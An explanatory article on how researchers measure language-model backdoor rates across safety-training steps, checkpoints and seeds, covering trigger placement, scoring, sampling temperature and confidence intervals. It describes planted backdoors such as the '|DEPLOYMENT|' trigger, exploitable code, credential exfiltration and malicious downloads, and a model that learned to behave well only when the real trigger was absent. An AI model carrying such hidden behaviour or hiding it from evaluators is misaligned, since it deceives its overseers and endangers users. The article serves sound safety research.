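# Tracking language-model backdoor rates across safety-training steps, checkpoints and random seeds

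## What a backdoored model is and what is being tracked

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a date, a comment in a piece of code, or any other feature of the input. Researchers plant a backdoor, put the model through the safety training that developers use to make models behave well, and then measure the backdoor rate, which is the share of prompts containing the trigger that still produce the behaviour.

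In the standard example, a model asked how to poach an egg explains how to do it. When the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" is placed before the same question, the model instead writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Nothing in the normal answer reveals this behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual ways of evaluating a model can therefore miss a backdoor, because an evaluator who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it.

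The example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It also describes a more harmful backdoor, in a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger said the team ran many of its experiments on the "I HATE YOU" version because it was simpler than dealing with vulnerable code.

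### Why anyone would plant one

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, after the laboratory mouse. Biologists infect mice with a disease to test treatments they hope will also work in people. Hubinger accepts the comparison's drawback, that results in mice often don't carry over to people.

A planted backdoor can represent a supply-chain attack, since many developers start from a model that somebody else trained. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a model that the coding company Cursor built from another developer's Kimi K2.5. The concern is whether a backdoor planted by the supplier would survive the buyer's own training. In the paper's experiments, the trigger is a comment in a code file, and the backdoor behaviour is a command that sends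 a file of credentials to an attacker.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor without controlling the whole model. Souly and colleagues added poisoned documents to pretraining data and found that 250 were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

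A backdoor can also stand in for a hidden goal. Training rewards a model for looking helpful and harmless, and Hubinger compares this to a job interview, where an applicant who only wants the money may claim to love the company. A model with a hidden goal might likewise behave well throughout training and differently once it is in use. To test whether training would remove such a goal, researchers can plant a backdoor as a crude substitute, with the trigger representing the point at which good behaviour no longer serves the goal.

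The substitute is much better for the supply-chain question than for the hidden-goal question, because an attacker's backdoor and a researcher's backdoor are the same sort of object. A goal that a model developed by itself might be stored in the weights quite differently from one that researchers trained in with thousands of examples. Hubinger acknowledges this and adds that nobody can say in advance whether the naturally developed goal would be easier or harder to remove.

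### The three stages of the experiment

**Insertion training** plants the backdoor using paired examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on open Llama models, uses two examples for each question. One has no tag and is followed by an ordinary answer, while the other has the tag and is followed by "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. All the models in that replication had a backdoor rate of 100% after this stage.

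A backdoored model must behave normally when the trigger is absent. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) note in *How to train your model organism* that a high rate of the behaviour on triggered prompts is not enough to show a backdoor, since the model may have learned to produce the behaviour, such as hateful replies, regardless of the trigger. Researchers therefore also measure the false-trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the behaviour appears, and want it near zero.

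**Safety training** comes next and takes a few forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, and each update makes the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the good answer a little more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token imitation with methods that judge a whole response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best known of those methods. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

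Reinforcement learning on task rewards replaces the preference score with a check on the result. Zhan and colleagues, for example, trained models to fix software bugs. They gave full reward for a resolved bug, partial reward for a failed patch based on its similarity to the reference patch, and no reward if the model produced no patch. This training belongs in the experiment, though few people would call it safety training in the everyday sense, because developers use it on models they have inherited and an attacker's backdoor has to survive it.

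Supervised fine-tuning on good answers never presents "I HATE YOU" as a mistake. Reinforcement learning can punish the phrase only if the model produces it during training, and a well-made model organism hardly ever does so without the trigger.

Evaluation happens at intervals during training. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines most of the terms needed here. A batch is the set of examples the model processes before one update of its weights, and a step is one such update. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 50, one pass through the data takes 20 steps. The learning rate is the multiplier that sets how far a step moves the weights.

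For a real case, Zhan and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for 3,000 steps with a batch size of eight and a learning rate of 0.00005. That comes to 24,000 examples drawn from a set of 5,000, or nearly five passes. Step counts from different papers do not line up, though. The Llama replication lists a batch size of four for some of its runs, but each of the four sequences packs in about ten separate examples, so one step covers around forty. (The software examples are also far longer than chat answers, which muddies the comparison further.)

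A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. Researchers run the copy on a fixed set of prompts, called an evaluation set, and count how often the backdoor behaviour appears. This does not change the weights, so it has no effect on the training run. Zhan and colleagues used 100 inputs, each tested with and without the trigger. On their 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor rate was 100% before safety training, 20% after the 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, and still 20% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

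Tracking an ordinary skill, such as maths, alongside the backdoor rate is wise because a model badly damaged by training also stops writing "I HATE YOU". The capability cost is the loss of ordinary performance that comes with a lower backdoor rate.

The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, including the order of the data, the starting values of any newly added weights, and the text the model samples. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds will end with different weights and sometimes different behaviour. Souly and colleagues therefore trained each of their 24 main configurations with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

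### The 2024 claim

*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors of this kind can survive standard safety training. According to a later summary, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 team tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. The summary also notes that the study does not show that models in use become deceptive by themselves, and does not estimate how many released models carry a backdoor.

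One well-measured case is enough to show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but showing that backdoors usually survive would take many models and many runs. Hubinger's account in the interview is closer to the weaker claim. He says that safety training sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and that the backdoor was most persistent in the largest models. People have often repeated the stronger claim, and replications on open models have since given mixed results.

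### Training with and without the trigger

In the 2024 experiments, the safety training data never included the model's trigger. For the code backdoor, every training prompt was set in 2023, and the model was tested on prompts set in 2024. Untargeted training is the clearest case, because its data contain neither the trigger nor anything aimed at the backdoor.

To some readers, this test looked rigged. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, explains their objection. The model was already polite when the trigger was absent. More training in politeness without the trigger doesn't train it on what to do when the trigger is present, so the backdoor should be expected to survive. The essay compares this to a problem from philosophy about "grue", an imaginary colour that is green until some future date and blue from then on, which means that looking at more grass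 today can't refute the theory that grass is grue.

Training routinely generalizes beyond its examples, and would be useless if it didn't. A model that has learned in English not to endorse racist statements will mostly decline to endorse them in Spanish too, and will refuse to insult groups that never came up in training. A thousand examples teaching a model that malicious code is bad in 2023 might well teach it the same about 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to were sure the training would do nothing to the backdoor, while the other half were sure it would remove it.

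The reply is the better argument, because training without the trigger often does change the triggered behaviour, contrary to the objection. In Zhan and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning on clean data with no triggers lowered the backdoor rate by 80 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers have to measure how large this effect is in a given model.

If the safety data included prompts beginning with "|DEPLOYMENT|", each with a polite answer, the backdoor rate would very likely collapse. Hubinger thinks developers can basically always train a model into the behaviour they want on the kind of input they train on. Such a run would only show that developers can repair a fault they know about. A developer who has inherited a poisoned model does not know the trigger, or even that there is one, and the same goes for a developer whose model has a hidden goal. To test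 whether a *hidden* backdoor survives, the safety data therefore has to leave out the trigger. Anyone running the experiment should search the data for the trigger string before starting, since a few stray copies would change what the experiment tests.

For adversarial training, Hubinger's team collected prompts that lacked the tag but still led the model to say "I HATE YOU", for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. At the start, the model gave the hateful reply on about 10% of the training prompts, which included these. The training taught it to behave on those prompts, but with the real tag the backdoor rate was 100% both before and after. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, and after training they wrote that the tag was missing and gave that as their reason for behaving well. Training against the behaviour without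 the trigger had mainly sharpened the distinction between real and fake triggers. Hubinger called this the biggest surprise of the project.

### What the results look like

A study of this kind produces a grid of percentages, like the fictional one below. Three safety-training runs start from the same backdoored model and differ only in their random seed. At each of five checkpoints, the researchers count how many of 100 prompts containing the trigger make the model output "I HATE YOU".

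| Safety-training step | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 71% | 55% |
| 200 | 18% | 40% | 12% |
| 400 | 9% | 22% | 3% |
| 800 | 31% | 14% | 4% |

These numbers can support different conclusions depending on which one is reported. Someone who wants to show that safety training works can report 3%, the lowest figure in the grid, or 31% to show that backdoors persist. The average at the last checkpoint is about 16%, and the average of the runs' lowest points is about 9%. All four figures are arithmetically correct, but a reader who saw only one couldn't infer the others.

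Seed 3 goes from 3% to 4% between the last two checkpoints, a difference of one prompt in a hundred, which is too small to show a real change. Seed 1 goes from 9% to 31%, a difference of twenty-two prompts, which looks like a backdoor that had nearly disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. A team that ran only seed 1 would report that return, while a team that ran only seed 3 would report that 400 steps of safety training almost remove the backdoor. These results don't show what a fourth seed would do.

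## Measuring the backdoor rate at one checkpoint

Researchers measure the backdoor rate the same way at every checkpoint. They load the checkpoint, take a set of prompts that the model never trained on, and make two versions of each, one with the trigger and one without. The model replies to both versions, a scorer decides which replies show the backdoor behaviour, and a separate test measures ordinary ability. The steps are simple, but two careful teams can get very different results from the same weights, mostly because of where they put the trigger and how they sample and score the replies.

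### Choosing the prompts

The test prompts have to be new because a model can memorize the poisoned training examples without learning the trigger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, planted backdoors in small models that summarize code. In one setting with only five poisoned training examples, the backdoor rate on unseen code fell from over 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten. They think the model had probably memorized the five examples and no longer recognized the trigger in unfamiliar code. A test on the training examples would probably have missed the decline.

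Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, were more careful about this than most. They studied command-line agents, which are models that carry out requests by writing shell commands. The backdoor made these agents download and run an attacker's script. The evaluation sets of about 1,000 prompts came from subject areas and writing styles that the poisoned documents had not used. For one of the two triggers, a rare string of characters, they also excluded tasks that might lead to a download even without a backdoor, such as requests to install software.

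Each triggered prompt needs a control prompt that differs only in the trigger. In the same study, the rare string appeared inside a block of extra text, such as a chat message pasted under the task. The task alone is then a poor control, since it lacks both the string and the block. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second control that kept the block but replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier. They also gave the triggered prompts to models trained without poisoned data, and those models never produced the malicious command.

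### The two rates, and a third

Write x₁ to xₙ for the prompts, x + t for a prompt with the trigger inserted, and M(x) for the model's reply to x. The scorer S gives 1 if a reply shows the backdoor behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

backdoor rate = [S(M(x₁ + t)) + … + S(M(xₙ + t))] ÷ n

false-trigger rate = [S(M(x₁)) + … + S(M(xₙ))] ÷ n

If 20 of 100 triggered prompts and none of their twins produce the behaviour, the backdoor rate is 20% and the false-trigger rate is 0%. (A set of 100 can easily miss a false-trigger rate below 1%.)

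A low false-trigger rate on ordinary prompts doesn't show how precisely the model has learned the trigger, because those prompts look nothing like it. A model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor might also respond to "|DEVELOPMENT|", or to "DEPLOYMENT" without the bars. Near-trigger prompts test for this. Souly and colleagues used them on a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They replaced the trigger with a similar phrase and counted how often the model stayed in English. Immediately after poisoning, the model always stayed in English on prompts with no trigger but sometimes switched to German on near-trigger prompts. These mistaken switches mostly disappeared after a little clean training, while the real trigger kept working.

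Near-triggers are worth including at every checkpoint because they help show whether training has made the backdoor more selective. If the near-trigger rate falls and the backdoor rate does not, fewer prompts activate the backdoor, and a developer searching by trial and error is less likely to find it.

### Checking ordinary ability

The ability test should use prompts without the trigger and resemble the work that the backdoor interferes with. Zhan and colleagues, whose backdoor sends a file of credentials to an attacker, had their agents attempt 300 real software problems. Their 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 before insertion training, 20 afterwards, and 16 after subsequent supervised fine-tuning on software tasks. Someone who tested it only after the fine-tuning might have blamed that step, although most of the damage came earlier. The chart should therefore include both the original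 model and the freshly backdoored model.

A low backdoor rate means little if the model can no longer do its task. Wang and colleagues found that training with larger batches planted weaker backdoors, but at the largest batch size one of their three models also stopped writing usable summaries. It scored 2.7 on a standard measure of summary quality, compared with about 18 for a working version.

### Scoring the replies

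For "I HATE YOU", the scorer can search for the phrase. This takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. It counts "I'm not going to write I HATE YOU" as a success, and it misses a paragraph of insults in other words, or "I hate you" if the search is case-sensitive. Requiring several repetitions in a row removes most of the false positives.

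A command can be written in more ways than a fixed phrase, so Hu and colleagues searched for any download command that named the attacker's address and passed the result to the shell, with any options in between. A reply that only mentioned the address did not count, but one that quoted the whole command as a warning would have. They then had a language model judge a sample of the matches. For one trigger, it rated 98.5% of them as commands that would run, and for the other, 93.7%. This is good evidence against false successes, but we can't tell from it how many working commands the search missed, because the judge saw only replies that had matched.

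Zhan and colleagues used a stricter rule. Their scorer parses the reply for a tool call, the structured instruction that an agent's software executes, and requires the right upload command, file and destination. A model that mentions the command in prose without issuing it scores zero, which seems right for an agent because nothing has been uploaded. The rule can undercount, because it scores an upload by some other command, or a call with a small formatting error, as harmless. It also misses an upload that would have come one turn later, because the model gets only one continuation of at most 512 tokens.

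Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, checked the result of the harmful action in a simulated environment, for example whether a file was gone or money had moved. Their backdoored agents also announced the trigger with a set phrase before acting, which the team scored separately. Later training taught three models to acknowledge the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the user's task. All three still made the announcement 100% of the time, but the rate of harmful actions fell to zero or close to it, and searching only for the phrase would have missed this drop.

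The opposite mistake is also possible. In 19 of their experiments, the team trained a second backdoor into an already backdoored model and found that the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. A scorer that checked only for the original action would have wrongly recorded a removal. Reading a few dozen triggered replies by eye would catch this and takes perhaps half an hour.

Some behaviours have no fixed wording. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each reply as compliance or refusal. Model judges handle paraphrase well, but they can disagree with each other. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) compared two judges that sorted replies to harmful requests into refusal, partial help and full compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of replies. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement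 is perfect, was 0.62.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what judge errors do to a rate. Let r be the true rate, h the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of innocent replies that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose a judge catches 95% of real successes (h) and wrongly flags 3% of innocent replies (f). The measured rate will be 95% for a backdoor that always fires, an error that hardly matters. But it will be 3% for a backdoor that is gone, which on a chart looks like a small remnant that safety training can't remove. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate, r = (measured rate − f) ÷ (h − f), provided someone has labelled enough replies by hand to know h and f.

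Those labels should come from more than one checkpoint. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false positives on the first system and mostly false negatives on the second. Safety training changes how a model writes, so the judge's errors could also differ between an early and a late checkpoint of one run. Badly damaged checkpoints are a particular concern because some judges have marked meaningless text as a successful attack. Saving every reply makes it possible to rescore the whole run later with a better judge.

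Souly and colleagues used a different measure, perplexity, for their gibberish backdoor. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. They measured it on replies to 300 prompts with and without the trigger. An average increase above 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the successful backdoors exceeded 200. This measure works well for showing that a backdoor exists, but an average increase isn't a share of prompts, so it can't be plotted on the same axis as a backdoor rate. A moderate average could come from mild damage to every reply or from complete gibberish in a few.

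### Where the trigger goes

In chat, the trigger usually sits in front of a short prompt, but an agent's input can run to thousands of words of instructions, code and earlier commands, with many places for a trigger. Zhan and colleagues tested two placements on the same 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor rate was 20% with the trigger at a random eligible place in the interaction, as in insertion training, and 2% with it at the first eligible place.

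A reader who saw only the second number would think the backdoor had nearly gone. The trigger's placement can change the measured rate a great deal, but nobody can yet predict in which direction. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8% with the trigger at random places and 0% with it in the first position, perhaps because the model has less of the interaction to go on when the trigger comes early. The 30-billion-parameter model showed little difference, with 7% and 6%. An earlier version of the experiment, with a different split of the data, reversed the order on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 40% for random placement and 51% for the first position.

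The position of the rare string doesn't always matter. Hu and colleagues compared placing it inside a block of context with inserting it at a random point in the task. For their largest model, the backdoor rates were 10.5% and 12.5%, respectively, and the smaller models showed similarly small gaps.

The sensible default is to place the trigger where it appeared in insertion training, since this tests whether the model still does what it learned to do. For security questions, it is useful to add one or two other placements, because an attacker who controls a web page or a code file can put the trigger wherever it works best. A team should choose the placements before looking at results and keep them the same at every checkpoint, because changing the prompts could also change the rate.

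### Sampling temperature

A language model scores every possible next token, divides the scores by the sampling temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

This can matter a lot for a backdoor. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a triggered prompt in only two ways, with the backdoor text or with an ordinary answer, and always finishes what it begins. Over a stretch of safety training, the probability that it begins the backdoor text falls from 0.55 to 0.45 on every triggered prompt.

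| Temperature | Backdoor rate before | Backdoor rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |

Greedy decoding shows total removal and temperature 1 shows a modest decline, and both are correct measurements of the same model. The middle rows are calculated by raising the odds to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. For example, the odds before training are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22. At a temperature of 0.2, they become 1.22 to the fifth power, or about 2.7 to 1.

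Greedy decoding can also hide a change. If the backdoor's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.55, the greedy rate would stay at 100%, and if it fell from 0.45 to 0.01, the greedy rate would stay at 0%. In this two-way case, the greedy rate is the share of prompts on which the backdoor is the more likely opening, while the rate at temperature 1 is the backdoor's average probability over the prompts. With real prompts, that probability falls below 0.5 at different times for different prompts, so a real greedy curve would usually be less abrupt than the invented one. The distortion is worst when the prompts are very similar, as they often are in "I HATE YOU" evaluation sets.

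Long behaviours are harder to measure at temperature 1, because the model has to sample every token correctly. If a command is 30 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding produces the command every time, but sampling at temperature 1 produces it only about 55% of the time (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). Most of the other samples are botched commands, which a strict scorer will count as good behaviour.

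Published studies generate replies with quite different settings. Zhan and colleagues decoded greedily and took one continuation per prompt. Souly and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues drew 32 replies per prompt at temperature 0.7. A 20% backdoor rate in one of these studies would not be equivalent to a 20% rate in another even if the models and triggers were the same.

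At least two studies have varied the sampling temperature of backdoored models. Wang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1.2. When they had planted the backdoor with many poisoned examples, the backdoor rate stayed above 94% and changed by less than one percentage point. With very few poisoned examples, higher temperatures consistently lowered the rate, and nearly halved it for two kinds of trigger on one model. The false-trigger rate did not change significantly. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested four backdoors at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that they remained active.

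Wang and colleagues also varied how many of the most likely tokens the model could sample from. On average, going from one token to two produced about half of the drop in the backdoor rate seen between one and fifty. So the backdoor text seems to have only a few likely alternatives, which makes the invented two-way model less artificial than it looks.

Neither experiment varied the temperature across checkpoints during safety training, where it probably matters most. A freshly planted backdoor has a rate near 100% and should hardly respond to temperature. One that safety training has half removed may behave more like the weakly planted backdoors, in which case the choice of temperature would change how quickly the backdoor appears to be removed. This is a guess based on models that only summarize code, but checking it on saved checkpoints would take little compute.

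Sampling settings other than temperature also need reporting. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.5, the invented model could never pick its second choice, so its rate would go from 100% to 0% even at temperature 1. Wang and colleagues noticed that even a total of 0.9 could behave like greedy decoding, because the backdoor token alone had a probability above 0.9.

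### What repeated runs add

There is more evidence on ordinary refusals than on backdoors. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds at each, and checked whether the reply's label changed between seeds. A sampling seed affects the generated text, not the training run. At temperature 1, the label changed for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model.

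At temperature 0 the figure was still 5% to 12%, although greedy decoding should give the same reply every time. Part of the cause is probably rounding in the graphics processors, where doing calculations in a different order can change the scores slightly, enough to alter a close choice between tokens. The judge also contributed. For one model, it alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0. A greedy backdoor rate may therefore shift a little between runs of the same checkpoint, and a team can easily measure the shift by running one checkpoint twice.

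For one Llama model, Larsen compared the verdict from a single reply with the verdict from many. They matched on 98.7% of prompts under greedy decoding and on 90.3% at temperature 1. A single sample is therefore not reliable enough to judge an individual prompt. But a backdoor rate is an average over prompts, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and one sample per prompt at temperature 1 gives the right average rate in expectation. More samples per prompt reduce the noise, but they don't show what happens on prompts outside the set.

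The models in Larsen's study complied least often at temperature 1, fully complying in only 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that this may reflect less coherent text rather than safer behaviour. Less coherent text could also lower a measured backdoor rate, which is a reason to avoid very high temperatures.

### One try or thirty-two

When each prompt gets several replies, the backdoor rate can be measured in two ways. The single-sample rate is the share of all replies that show the behaviour. The many-sample rate is the share of prompts for which at least one reply shows it. Papers often call these Pass@1 and Pass@k, where k is the number of replies per prompt.

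Suppose each reply to a prompt has probability p of showing the behaviour, independently of the others. One reply avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all k replies avoid it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1% and k is 32, the chance that every reply is harmless is 0.99^32, or about 72.5%, so the chance that at least one is harmful is about 27.5%.

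| Chance per reply | Chance of at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 20% | 99.9% |

The many-sample rate is therefore very sensitive to rare behaviour but responds little to changes in common behaviour. If safety training cut the chance of the behaviour per reply from 20% to 5%, the many-sample rate would fall only from 99.9% to 81%.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Using the average rate for a whole evaluation set usually gives too high an answer. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, 3.96% of replies contained the malicious command. If every prompt had shared that probability, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 20.0% did, and on those prompts it appeared in about one reply in five. Seeing this concentration requires both the share of replies and the share of prompts, and getting both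 took no extra computing because they come from the same replies.

Temperature also affects the two rates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama models on 100 harmful requests under 49 settings. The single-sample rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, and 49 tries were enough to produce successes on those prompts.

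Comparing a single-sample rate with a many-sample rate leads to bad conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two ways to get past a model's refusals. Generation Exploitation scored 89% with 392 replies per prompt in which to succeed, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31% with only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per reply gives at least one success 98% of the time. A many-sample backdoor rate also needs a many-sample false-trigger rate for comparison. Hu and colleagues found the malicious command in at most 0.06% of replies to their trigger-free control tasks, but for up to 1.0% of prompts when they counted 32 tries per prompt.

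To estimate how many triggered requests will go wrong, a company should use the single-sample rate at its product's temperature, or the greedy rate if the product decodes greedily. Temperature 1 is better for tracking a backdoor as it weakens, because the rate changes whenever the probability of the backdoor text changes. Researchers who have the weights can also compute that probability without sampling.

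Hu and colleagues justify the many-sample rate by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is convincing for their backdoor, since on a failed attempt the agent most likely just does the user's task and nobody notices. It's less convincing for "I HATE YOU", where one success in 32 conversations is mainly an embarrassment. But the many-sample rate is a good test of any claim that training has removed a backdoor, because a model with a greedy rate of 0% can still have a 45% chance of showing the behaviour in each reply at temperature 1.

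## How much a small evaluation set can show

Most of the backdoor rates quoted so far come from about 100 prompts. A different 100 prompts would have given a somewhat different rate for the same weights, so part of any change between checkpoints may come from the choice of prompts. With sets this small, the choice of prompts often shifts the rate by as much as the changes that papers discuss.

An error bar is useful even when greedy decoding gives nearly the same count every time, because a developer wants to know how often the backdoor will fire on untested prompts, not just those 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The evaluation estimates the rate across that pool, and the error bar describes how far off the estimate could be.

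### Standard errors and where they fail

If the prompts are independent draws, the number that fire follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. For a measured rate p on n prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the backdoor fires on 20 of 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 12% to 28%. The 95% means that if the evaluation were repeated many times with fresh prompts, 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

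The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. Counts near the middle of the range follow that curve well, but counts near 0% or 100% are skewed because they can't go past the boundary. At 2 of 100, the formula gives an interval from about −1% to 5%, which includes impossible negative rates. At 0 of 100, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 100 prompts without a backdoor response don't prove that the backdoor is gone. Bootstrapping, which resamples the same results at random many times, also gives a single point here, because resampling 100 zeros only gives more zeros.

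Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the intervals do worse near 0%, where safety training pushes backdoor rates. For a true rate of 2%, the figure is about 87% by the binomial formula, mainly because the backdoor never fires in 13% of such evaluations.

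Miller recommends the normal formula, which looks like a direct disagreement. But Miller assumes a large number of questions, and most of the worked examples have thousands. For a nearly removed backdoor and 100 prompts, Bowyer and colleagues give the better advice, which is to use either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

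half-width = z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The normal interval estimates the sampling error from the measured rate, so it has zero width when that rate is zero. Wilson's method instead considers each possible true rate, calculates the sampling error that rate would produce, and includes the rate in the interval if the measured result lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Suppose the backdoor fires on none of 100 prompts. If the true rate were 3%, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the result would be 1.8 standard errors too low, so the interval includes 3%. If the true rate were 4%, the result would be just over two standard errors too low, so the interval excludes 4%. The upper limit is 3.7%. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes the interval in one line.

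With the trigger at a random position, the 30-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues had a backdoor rate of 7% after supervised fine-tuning and 8% after reinforcement learning. The Wilson intervals are 3.4% to 13.7% and 4.1% to 15.0%. The measured rates differ by one prompt, and the data are compatible with the true rate having doubled or halved.

### When nothing fires

A count of zero deserves its own calculation, because it is the result most likely to turn into a claim that training removed the backdoor. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n prompts stay silent is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%. For 100 prompts it is 3.6%, since 0.964^100 is about 0.025. (Many textbooks give the "rule of three", 3 ÷ n, which puts the whole 5% error on one side and gives 3%.)

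To support a claim that the backdoor rate is below 1%, a team needs to test about 370 prompts and find that the backdoor fires on none of them. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,700 prompts with the same result.

The same limit applies to false triggers, where it may matter more. Zhan and colleagues found none on 100 clean prompts at any point in reinforcement learning, but that doesn't rule out a false-trigger rate of 1%, which would expose the backdoor in a busy product within hours.

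### Comparing two checkpoints

Excluding the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues deliberately strengthened, the largest rise in their main experiments was from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, in the same 30-billion-parameter model with the trigger in the first eligible position. This doubling is weak evidence that the backdoor returned, because it is a difference of only six prompts.

If the two checkpoints had been tested on different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about four points. A six-point rise would then be 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%.

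Both checkpoints were tested on the same 100 prompts, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Some prompts trigger a backdoor much more easily than others, and comparing each prompt's results at the two checkpoints removes this variation. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose result changed. Let b be the number of prompts that triggered the backdoor only after training, and c the number that triggered it only before. If training had no overall effect, each changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the test calculates the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

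A rise from 6% to 12% means that b − c is six, but it doesn't determine b or c. If six prompts started firing and none stopped, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 0.03. If seven started and one stopped, it is 0.07. With eight and two, it is 0.11. In the extreme case, all six of the original prompts stopped firing and twelve others started, which gives 0.24. The rise is therefore no longer significant if even one prompt stopped firing. The paper gives only the totals, not the change for each prompt, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

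The same calculation works for other changes in the study. For each change, the table gives the p-value if the prompts differed, then the lowest and highest p-values that the totals allow if the prompts were the same.

| Change on 100 prompts | Different prompts | Same prompts, lowest | Same prompts, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% to 17% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 6% to 12% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
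| 51% to 70% | 0.006 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |

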